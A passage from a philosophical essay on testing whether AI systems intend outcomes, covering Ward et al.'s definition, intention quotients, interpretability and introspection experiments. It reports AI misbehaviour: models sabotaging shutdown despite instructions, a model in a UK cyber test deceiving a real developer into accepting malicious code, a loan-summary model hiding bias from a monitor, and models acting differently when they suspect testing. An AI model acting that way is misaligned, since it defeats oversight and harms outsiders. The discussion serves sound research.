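List supports his realism with an analogy. Physicists explain the motion of bodies well by assuming that gravity exists, which is evidence that it does. Likewise, if we explain a system well by assuming that it is an agent, that is evidence that it is one.

The analogy supports the general form of the argument, which is common in science, but gives less support to any particular view of what an agent is. Newton's theory predicted the planets' movements extremely well, which was good evidence that something made them move that way, but not that it was a force acting across empty space. Einstein later replaced that force with the curvature of space and time. Similarly, the success of an intentional explanation could show that something in a machine plays the role of a goal without showing whether the machine knows what it is doing in Anscombe's sense.

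Dennett preferred to compare beliefs to centres of gravity rather than to gravity itself. An engineer can predict how a hoop will tip by treating all its weight as if it were at one point in the empty space in the middle. This works because of how the weight is spread around the hoop. We cannot tell from good predictions alone whether a machine's "goal" is like gravity, which acts on things, or like the hoop's centre of gravity, which is a convenient summary of many separate parts. To find out, someone would have to change the supposed goal inside the machine and see whether its behaviour changed to match.

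How much a good explanation proves also depends on the alternatives. In his 2024 draft of *Can AI systems have free will?*, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent. In the later version he requires only good explanatory reasons, but he still excludes thermostats and chess computers by a demanding standard. He says we should not credit a system with free will unless viewing it as a choice-making agent is clearly superior to the alternatives. He thinks this view isn't clearly superior for a chess computer, because we can describe the computer as a function that takes each position to the next. If an AI system is so complex that such explanations are "practically infeasible", he thinks we may treat it as we treat people.

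But which explanations are feasible depends on who is explaining. Dennett used a chess computer as his example because nobody could manage without the intentional stance, while List uses one as an example of a machine we can explain without it. An administrator who cannot read a neural network may have to talk about what the disk-space agent wants. Suppose its developers discovered that it always deletes the largest file that nobody has opened for a year. She could then use that rule instead and would probably predict the agent's behaviour better, so she would have needed to talk about wants only because she did not know the rule.

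Dennett's stockbroker example shows another way an intentional explanation can be hard to replace. The Martians know everything about the particles but still miss the pattern that the many ways of ordering shares have in common. Only this kind of indispensability is good evidence about the system itself, and List's two counterfactuals are a better test for it than feasibility is.

That test gives an awkward result for List's own example. If someone changed the chess program's scoring rule so that it valued knights above queens, its moves would change systematically. The new goal would explain the changes, whereas a table of positions and next moves would only record them. List acknowledges in a footnote that a description that still needs the scoring rule may not have eliminated choice. He also allows that agency can be narrow or rich, so it seems more consistent to say that the chess program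 has a very narrow kind than to say that it has none because we find it easy to understand.

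## Can an observer test whether a machine intended a particular outcome?

If changing a chess program's scoring rule changes its moves, we have evidence that it pursues a goal. This kind of evidence doesn't show whether a system intended a particular result, such as the loss of last month's records. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose testing this by asking, roughly, whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the result had been certain to happen anyway.

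### Would doing nothing have been just as good?

By their definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

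To apply this we need a number for how good each result is for the agent, which decision theorists call its *utility*. Suppose the disk-space agent's utility is 1 if the disk ends up with free space and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting the archive then earns 1 and doing nothing earns 0. Now imagine that the agent does nothing, but that we guarantee one of the outcomes for it:

| Outcome we guarantee | Utility of doing nothing | Verdict |
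|---|---|---|
| The disk has free space | 1 | Intended, as the end |
| The archive is gone | 1, because its removal frees space | Intended, as a means |
| Last month's records are lost | 0, because the disk is still full | Side effect |

For the last row, we have to imagine that the archive stays where it is but the records become unrecoverable in some other way, such as through a fault in the backup system.

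The test gives different results if a technician uses the same command to delete the archive because she wants to ruin a colleague. Her utility is 1 if the records are lost and 0 if they survive. Guaranteeing free space gives her no utility, so the free space is a side effect and the loss of the records is what she intends. Like the software agent, she intends to remove the archive as a means.

On this definition, an agent can foresee a result without intending it. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have burned the garage even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is a side effect. Likewise, if the disk-space agent had read a note about the backups, the loss of the records would still be a side effect. The definition covers only what lawyers call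 direct intent, which is narrower than some other legal grades of intent. It also concerns the intention *with which* someone acts, which Ward and colleagues distinguish from acting intentionally. The definition therefore doesn't settle whether Anscombe's paid pumper, who knows about the poison and doesn't care, poisons the household intentionally.

The basic definition needs two repairs. The first is for agents who have several reasons. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would make her give. If just one of these outcomes were guaranteed whether or not she gave, giving might still be better than keeping her money. The refined definition therefore lets us guarantee several outcomes together. It also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would be enough, so that getting the charity's newsletter doesn't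 count as one of her reasons.

The other repair excludes outcomes that come about by luck. A spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. Sometimes the signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits a mine anyway. The spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did. The final definition therefore applies to an outcome only on the occasions when the agent's choice caused it.

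### Arrows and beliefs

Ward and colleagues make this exact with *structural causal influence models*. Each model is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with rules for how each value depends on the others. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities and the rest are facts about the world. In the disk-space case, arrows run from the decision to the archive's removal, from the removal to free space, and from free space to utility. Another arrow runs from the removal to the lost records, which have no outgoing arrows. To guarantee an outcome, we ignore the arrows that lead into it and set its value by hand.

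Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to its utility. The loss of the records is not on any such path, so an observer who accepts the diagram can tell from it that the agent did not intend to lose them.

The diagram has to represent the world as the agent believes it to be. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a diagram of Louis's beliefs, no arrow leads from hitting this pedestrian to his uncle's death, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by hitting the pedestrian. An agent also cannot intend a result that it believes it has no influence over. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner allowed this. Under it, a video app's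 recommendation program could intend a user to fall asleep with the app running, which would increase viewing time, even though nothing it recommends can send the user to sleep.

Louis's case resembles Davidson's climber, whose nerves make him drop the man on his rope, but appealing to the climber's beliefs does not help. He knows that loosening his grip would rid him of the weight, so if we treat the loosening as his decision, the definition counts getting rid of the weight as intended. We get the right answer only if we already know that his hands slipped and he decided nothing. We can use the definition to work out what a decision was for, but we need some other way to tell whether there was a decision.

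The verdict can also depend on how we draw the causal diagram. Bennett objected that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to *seem* dead. If we draw an arrow from their deaths to their seeming dead, and another from there to the enemy's surrender, guaranteeing the deaths would bring about the surrender without a raid, so the bomber intends them. If we draw the deaths and the appearance of death as separate effects of the bombs, the deaths become a side effect. The first diagram seems more accurate, since being dead makes people seem dead, but the definition doesn't require us to use it.

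### Leaving out the utility

An observer rarely knows a machine's utility or its model of the world, so Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the definition. The observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the system changes what it does. If the disk already has plenty of free space and the agent leaves the archive alone, that is evidence that it deletes archives to free space. If the records are already lost and the agent still deletes the archive, losing them was not its reason.

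They prove that the behavioural definition and the belief-based one always agree if the system meets two conditions:

- **It is robustly optimal.** However we change its environment, it does whatever gives it the highest expected utility.
- **It acts only for gain.** It departs from the alternative we are comparing, such as doing nothing, only if that earns it strictly more.

The disk-space case shows why the theorem needs the condition about gain. Once free space is certain, deleting the archive and doing nothing both earn 1. An agent that broke the tie by deleting the archive would look as if it did not care about free space.

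Robust optimality is a much stronger assumption, and the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on it. Suppose that we guarantee free space and the agent stops deleting. We can conclude that free space was its reason if the agent always does what is best for it, since then its behaviour changed only because something else became at least as good. But if it sometimes misreads its instructions or reacts to a stray word in them, the change may have nothing to do with free space. The opposite inference has the same weakness, because an agent that deletes the archive from a half-empty disk may want free space but have failed to check the disk.

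The assumption also excludes mistaken beliefs. A system that responded in the best way to every possible change would have to track how its environment really works. Louis is wrong about who the pedestrian is, so the theorem does not cover him. It also does not cover a disk-space agent that is wrong about the backups, the sort of agent we would most want to ask about after an accident.

So we can use the theorem to work out what an ideally rational agent intends, but not to establish that a machine is an agent. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under the behavioural definition, any system that adapts may count as having intentions. A thermostat would, because it leaves the boiler off if someone else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues think attributing intentions is more appropriate the better we can model the system as rational, a view close to Dennett's intentional stance. They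 call the belief-based definition "subjective", meaning only that it refers to the agent's own model and utility. A machine could have both without having the knowledge of its own actions that Anscombe thought essential.

### The coin at the end of the level

The behavioural test works well on a video game called CoinRun, in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained a program on these levels and then moved the coin. The program ran past the coin to the end of the level.

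Ward and colleagues apply their definition to this experiment. When the coin was directly in front of the program, the program was certain to get it, yet it kept heading for the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient reason. A second program, trained on levels with coins in many different places, went for the coin wherever it was and stopped heading for the end, so by their definition it did intend to get the coin.

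On ordinary levels, "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predict the same moves, so watching the first program play normally could not show which was true. The experimenters had to separate the coin from the end of the level. This is easy in a game where they can put the coin anywhere and the program has no reason to take into account who put it there.

### Bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In one demonstration they told it to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting and agreed if the user had already suggested a banana, but went on hinting if the user suggested an apple. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

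In another demonstration, GPT-4 was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered the user towards "monkey" first, then moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. Under the test, a system should stop pursuing a means once it has achieved it, as GPT-4 did here.

The definition gives a more doubtful result when applied to a translation request. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Because guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed what GPT-4 did, the definition implies that it had translated the instructions *in order that* the user would know how to make C-4.

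Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with explosives until the user named C-4, much as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. In that case, it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Or it may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They think instructing the user may then have been intentional.

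The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and named an explosive. An experimenter could separate the two by naming C-4 without saying that the user knows how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the word would explain the refusal, and the refusal would no longer be evidence of an intention. The "apple" version of the breakfast game is a control of this kind, and the translation case needed one too.

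This problem is likely to arise often, because experimenters usually change a language model's situation by changing the text it is given, and a small change can have a large effect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) interrupted a model's written reasoning at 240 points and added a single sentence. A sentence asserting that the model's second-choice action was correct moved the model's preference towards that action. Comparison with neutral sentences of a similar form showed that the content mattered more than the addition of text. The effect was weaker later in the reasoning. We would expect this if the model were gradually settling on a plan, because intentions, according to Bratman, resist reconsideration. But we would also expect it if a long argument for one action made that action the most likely continuation.

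### How close to the best way of hitting someone?

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) use the example of a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. They measure how close the car's behavior came to the most effective way of hitting someone.

They represent the situation as a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each one, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Software then works out how probable a collision is under the car's own policy, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any comparable policy could give. From these they calculate an *intention quotient*:

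**intention quotient = (car's own probability − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)**

The quotient is 1 if the car did everything possible to cause a collision and 0 if it did everything possible to avoid one. If different policies could make a collision anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent likely, and the car's policy made it 70 per cent likely, the quotient would be (70 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 0.75. The difference between the highest and lowest probabilities, here 80 percentage points, is the *scope of agency*. When it is small, the car could have done little to change the chance of a collision, so the quotient is weak evidence of intention.

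In their simulation, a car on a slippery road hits a pedestrian who has stepped out near a parked truck that blocks the view. The car's quotient is 0.73, which looks damning, but its scope of agency is only 0.18. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore create similar scenarios, with a drier road, a more cautious pedestrian or no truck, and average the results. They repeat this for three driving programs that are almost impossible to tell apart in the original crash:

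| Driving program | Scenarios examined | Average quotient | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | Not enough evidence |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | Evidence against intent |

They chose 0.75 and 0.25 as the thresholds for the two clear verdicts and required an average scope of agency of at least 0.5.

The quotient has an advantage over a yes-or-no test because an agent can intend something and pursue it imperfectly. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method, explains that a program may fall short of the best policy because its training ended too soon, it was balancing several goals, or it learned in a slightly different environment. The thesis also adds a measure of commitment, by which an agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high for as long as the outcome is possible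 but not yet practically certain. This measure is closer than a single average to what Bratman means by an intention.

But the quotient cannot separate an aim from a side effect that always comes with it. Suppose that deleting the archive is certain to lose the records, and that leaving it alone is certain to keep them. If the disk-space agent and the saboteur both delete it, both have a quotient of 1 for losing the records, with the largest possible scope of agency. Varying the size of the disk or the age of the files won't help if deleting the archive destroys the records every time. Ward's method separates the two cases by using a hypothetical in which the records are lost while the archive stays in place. The quotient is useful to a crash investigator who wants to know whether a car was steering towards people or merely failing to avoid them, but it is not suited to the question that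 the doctrine of double effect raises.

The method also requires a complete model of the environment. The simulated street needed about 120,000 states, and nobody could list every state of a company's servers. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also acknowledge that a policy does not reveal what an agent believes, which is partly why they claim only incomplete evidence of intent. For example, a car that mistook pedestrians for plastic bags might score as high as one that aimed at people.

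### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why it is hard to establish what language models believe and what goals they have. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Many of the same difficulties arise for other intentions.

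A reflex can look like a strategy. For example, a dog might whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then go out to play when its owner opens it. The dog may be exploiting what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could find out more by being obviously sceptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it is probably not thinking about the owner's beliefs.

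Smith and colleagues describe a similar puzzle about a language model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model came to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to hide its reasons from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities without understanding why training rewarded this. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task was so narrow, but only further experiments could confirm it.

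Role-play also makes it hard to test for intent. In one test, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Asked what sort of person would write instructions like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher. Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed there was a President to deceive. It may have said something false as an actor does on stage, without trying to fool anyone.

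Role-play is a weaker excuse when a model has tools. If a model playing a saboteur runs a delete command on a real server, it deletes real files. Whether it intended to do so depends on whether it took the server to be part of the role-play.

An apparent lie may also be a sincere mistake. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It then claimed to be Qwen and was very difficult to talk out of it. In the secret service test and others like it, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing almost always led it to call itself Gemini again. Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was just obeying its instructions, but telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original instructions probably changed what the model believed about itself. An observer who knows that the model is Gemini,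 and has heard it say so elsewhere, could easily mistake its claim to be Qwen for a lie.

These puzzles reflect a general problem with inferring mental states from behaviour. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess what an animal wants, because most animals want to eat, escape, fight or mate. If a hungry dog ignores a covered bowl, we can infer that it doesn't know there is food inside. We have no comparable list of drives for language models. It doesn't help to say that a model wants to reduce its training error, just as we learn little about what a dog is thinking by saying that it wants to spread its genes. When we know neither the beliefs nor the desires, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

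Intentions are even harder to test in conversation, because in a chat a model can act only by writing. If it asserts something and later denies it, an observer has no other behavior to show which statement it believes. An agent with tools provides more evidence. If the disk-space agent reported that nothing depended on the archive, but had first made a private copy of the records, the copying would be evidence that it didn't believe its own report.

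Researchers have also built programs to interpret agents' behavior. The program in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) estimates agents' beliefs and desires from records of their actions, then uses these estimates to predict their goals. When the researchers altered the estimated beliefs, the prediction for the original goal fell, as it should have, but only by 0.024 on average across 237 cases with unfamiliar agents. Because they altered only the program's estimates, the experiment shows how the program arrives at an interpretation. We would still need to intervene on the agents to find out whether that interpretation is right.

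### Why resist being switched off?

Smith and colleagues recommend a 2025 case study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda as an example of how to investigate the reasons for a model's behaviour. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that some language models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda wanted to know whether the models were trying to preserve themselves or were confused about their instructions.

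In their version of the experiment, a model has to fetch maths problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, it learns that fetching the next problem will shut it down, so that it can't finish the task. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went ahead and fetched the problem immediately. Even stopping to save its work counted as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in the following proportions of 1,000 runs:

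| What the experimenters told the model | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The model also complied in every run when the shutdown came only after it had finished its task. With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid the shutdown in 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, but they did not rule out such a drive.

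By Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its task intends to stay on. One of their examples is a robot that resists being switched off because it has to fetch coffee. Staying on is a means for the robot, and the question in the case study is whether it was ever more than that for the language models. Letting a model finish its task first comes close to guaranteeing its end and then checking whether it still tries to stay on.

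Clear instructions do not stop every model from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. The wording and position of the instructions made a large difference, but some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to. Ambiguity is unlikely to explain such a high rate. A strong tendency to finish tasks would explain both sets of results, even if the models had no wish to survive.

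### Real people in a practice attack

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated company network and had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it invented several identities and pressed a real software developer to accept malicious code.

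The methods described above could easily show that the model intended the developer to accept the code. It sent emails to push for this, and when someone else identified the code as malicious, it swapped in a new version. It is harder to say whether the model intended to attack an innocent outsider. In its written reasoning it judged that GitHub, the site where the developer's code was stored, was probably real, but iTnews reports that it seems to have taken the developers for part of the exercise. If so, it meant to deceive this person but not a bystander, just as Louis killed his uncle without intending to. An experimenter could test this by repeating the run and telling the model that the developer has nothing to do with the exercise.

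Even then, the model might not believe it. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that this suspicion shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for the later Claude Mythos 5.2. A model's conduct in a test may therefore not show what it would do if it believed the situation was real. For example, a disk-space agent may spare the archive on a test server only because it expects someone to check.

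## Do a machine's internal states and self-reports reveal what it intends?

A model may behave well in a test only because it detects signs that someone is watching, so an engineer can try looking inside it. A language model is a file of numbers, and its developers can record or alter any step of its computation, whereas nobody can read a person's plans by looking inside her head.

Examining a machine's internal states gives a mechanistic description, which is still in the third person. It can answer some objections to judging by behaviour. It would show that Block's machine was only looking up its responses. It could help with deviant causation, if it showed whether a representation of the result kept guiding the system towards that result. It could also narrow down the many combinations of beliefs and desires that fit the same conduct. For example, a record of GPT-4's internal states might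 have settled whether it connected explosives with the French instructions it translated.

Baker's objection, by contrast, does not depend on missing data. If intending requires a system to think of itself as itself, the engineer would first need to know what such a thought looks like in a network. People who think agency requires felt experience will ask what feelings look like there. Anscombe's view poses less of a problem for the engineer, because she did not deny that an observer can find out what an agent is intentionally doing.

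### A rhyme chosen in advance

Before a language model outputs a token, it converts the text so far, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers look for a pattern in the activations that corresponds to an idea, such as rabbits. They then weaken the pattern, strengthen it or swap it for another, and see whether the output changes.

The second step matters because a pattern can carry information that the model doesn't use. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) could easily read a model's uncertainty about the next token from its activations. But when they pushed the activations along most of the patterns that carried this information, the uncertainty hardly changed.

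The clearest experiment on planning concerns poetry. Anthropic gives the example of a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which its model Claude completed with a line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found a pattern for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. They had guessed that it wrote word by word, without much forethought. When they suppressed the pattern, Claude ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases Claude ended its line with the planted word. For instance, a line about moonlight that had ended in "night" now described a meadow and ended in "verdant green".

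This looks like a plan because the earlier words change too. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a strict standard for planning. One representation must cause both the target word and the earlier wording that makes it possible. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". By this standard, the early words of Claude's line are means to the last one, a little like Vashti's cracking the egg to make a soufflé.

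How common such planning is remains unsettled. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of it in 23 openly available models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing the rhyme patterns in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters altered the words before the rhyme by more than random variation would. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion, it did not. Even large models seldom plan far ahead, according to *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*

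*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a stress test covering 8,640 lines of verse, casts the most doubt on planning. In the open models it tested, intervening at the end of the first line had no effect on the rhyme, and the models seemed to choose the rhyming word only as they wrote it. They may have been too small to plan, or they may have stored a plan in a form the researchers' tools could not detect, since even the original study found patterns for planned words in only about half of its poems. Failing to find a plan is therefore much weaker evidence against planning than a successful intervention is for it.

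*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines a language model with a less modest goal than finding a rhyme: it has to find its way across a grid. From the model's activations, the researchers recovered a rough map showing its own position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves broadly fitted the map and plans. But decoding alone shows only that the information is present, and the researchers say that no established method exists for attributing goals to such systems.

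An engineer could use these techniques on the disk-space agent. Suppose the agent had read the note about the backups, and a pattern for the lost records was active when it output the delete command. If suppressing that pattern left the command unchanged, but suppressing a pattern for free space stopped it, the loss would look like a foreseen side effect. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues proposed, but the engineer would not have to add a sentence to the agent's instructions, which might change its behaviour for some unrelated reason. Altering activations has hazards too, since pushing them too far makes a model produce garbled text.

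### Rules that change themselves

Experiments like these can detect only aims that somebody has thought to look for. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) propose a more general check that would rule out some systems as agents, whatever their aims.

Their complaint about behavioural tests is that the reasoning goes in a circle. If we infer agency only from outward behaviour, then behaviour becomes the mark of agency, and a system that merely mimics an agent passes. They add that behaviour can also hide a capacity. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They therefore sort systems by how they process information:

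- **Class I** systems react to each input and have no memory.
- **Class II** systems have internal states, so their responses also depend on past inputs, but the rule for combining the two stays fixed.
- **Class III** systems change the rule itself as a result of their own earlier activity.

Belonging to the third class is, they argue, a necessary condition for agency. They say plainly that it is not sufficient.

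The circularity objection succeeds against anyone who defines agency as a kind of behaviour, but it is weaker against List, who treats successful explanations of behaviour as fallible evidence of something beyond the behaviour itself. Kagan and colleagues' condition resembles the adaptability that Floridi and Sanders required, except that Kagan and colleagues want agency to be an objective feature of the system, independent of an observer's frame of reference.

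Kagan and colleagues probably haven't eliminated the need for an observer, because someone still has to decide what counts as a rule and what counts as a state. They list on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the second, although a bang-bang thermostat also switches fully on or off. A language model is harder to place. Its parameters stay the same while it works on a task, which suggests the second class. But the text it has already produced affects how it processes the next token, and one could call that a change of rule.

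Even with a clear verdict, we would not know what a system intends. Kagan and colleagues distinguish their sense of adaptivity from learning, in which a system changes in pursuit of a goal or reward. So a system could meet their condition without pursuing anything.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

We usually find out what a person intends by asking. A language model will answer too, but its answer is useful evidence only if a different internal state would have led to a different answer.

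*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first released in 2025, tested this by altering models' internal states. In the experiment most relevant to intention, a Claude model read a sentence and was asked what word came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, the researchers inserted a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had said it, and then asked whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Models typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

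The researchers then repeated the exchange, but this time they planted the activation pattern for "bread" in the model's processing of the original sentence, before the inserted word. The model now often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Planting the pattern for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did planting "bread" after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, showed the effect most strongly across 50 pairs of sentences and words.

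So these models judged whether the word was theirs partly from a trace of what they had been about to say, not only by rereading the conversation, as the detective would. That makes them different from a program that reads its own log. But the researchers typed in the word "bread"; the planted pattern did not produce it. Like Wittgenstein's leaves, the model claimed an intention that had brought nothing about. A system that can be wrong in this way has at most something like a memory of an intention, which falls short of practical knowledge.

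Another of Lindsey's experiments gives a clearer success rate. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into it, and asked whether it noticed one. The model succeeded only if it said it noticed a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 did this about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect anything. Some of the failures were strange. After the researchers injected the pattern for "ocean", one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

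Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. The experiments used few prompts and put the models in a situation that never arises in ordinary use, and a pattern labelled "bread" may also represent something else in the model. He also thinks the mechanisms could be shallow and specialised. To label a word as unintended, a model might need only a circuit that checks how likely the word was, given the model's earlier activity.

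### Swapping the haggis

Asvin G. and Lindsey followed up the work on disowned words using Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. When a model trained for conversation is asked to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, the choice of food is largely fixed before the model outputs its first word. Answers from a model without that training vary across many more foods. The researchers let Llama answer freely, then asked it whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Before it replied, they replaced its stored activations for the original question with those for a question about haggis. Llama then wrongly reported that someone else had written its opening words. The researchers could produce this mistake in all eight topics they tried, though success sometimes depended on when they made the swap.

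They could also do the reverse. In five of the subjects, when they really had written the opening words, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone had done so. After they swapped in activations matching those words, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The swap worked even when Asvin G. and Lindsey made it just before the verdict, so Llama seems to compare its answer with the stored topic only when somebody asks. A shopper can also check her receipt against her list to learn whether she bought what she meant to, but that isn't how she knew what she was doing in the shop. Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and did not test agents, whose own words are mixed with file contents and tool output.

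Evidence about agents is less clear. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5 recognised inserted answers that went against its preferences in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, with no false alarms. In longer tasks, whether models disowned earlier steps depended partly on hidden formatting quirks and on whether the task had succeeded. If an administrator asks the disk-space agent whether it meant to delete the archive, its answer may also depend partly on these factors.

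### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models in the injection experiment were noticing thoughts. An injected pattern makes a model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would give the same answers. To test this, they left the activations alone in some trials and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a subject. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers added "someone manipulated the text" as a third answer, neither model could reliably distinguish altered prompts from injected patterns.

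They also argue that accuracy would not be enough. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers passed some threshold, and it might be right every time without representing anything about the system's thoughts. The experiment with disowned words is fully open to this second criticism. It is less open to the first, because planting an unrelated word was also odd but did not make models claim "bread".

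Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran the injection test on two very large open models with 821 different concepts. Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple". The models seem to detect that something has happened and then guess what it was. Some of their reports were plainly false. Under one setting, Qwen said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

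According to *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), injecting a pattern into small models can make them more likely to answer "yes" in general, even to questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

Training also affects the reports. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, located separate mechanisms for noticing an injection and for naming it. When they removed the pattern that normally leads one open model to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent and its false alarms from 0 to 7 per cent. They suspect that models learn during training to deny having thoughts. Wording can change the results as well. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a document explaining introspection helped one model but cut another's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. A model's denial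 that it intended something is therefore no better evidence than a confession.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act, but this text cannot always be read as a record of why they did what they did. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found that it estimated the sum while separately working out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

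In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question and wrote arguments for it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

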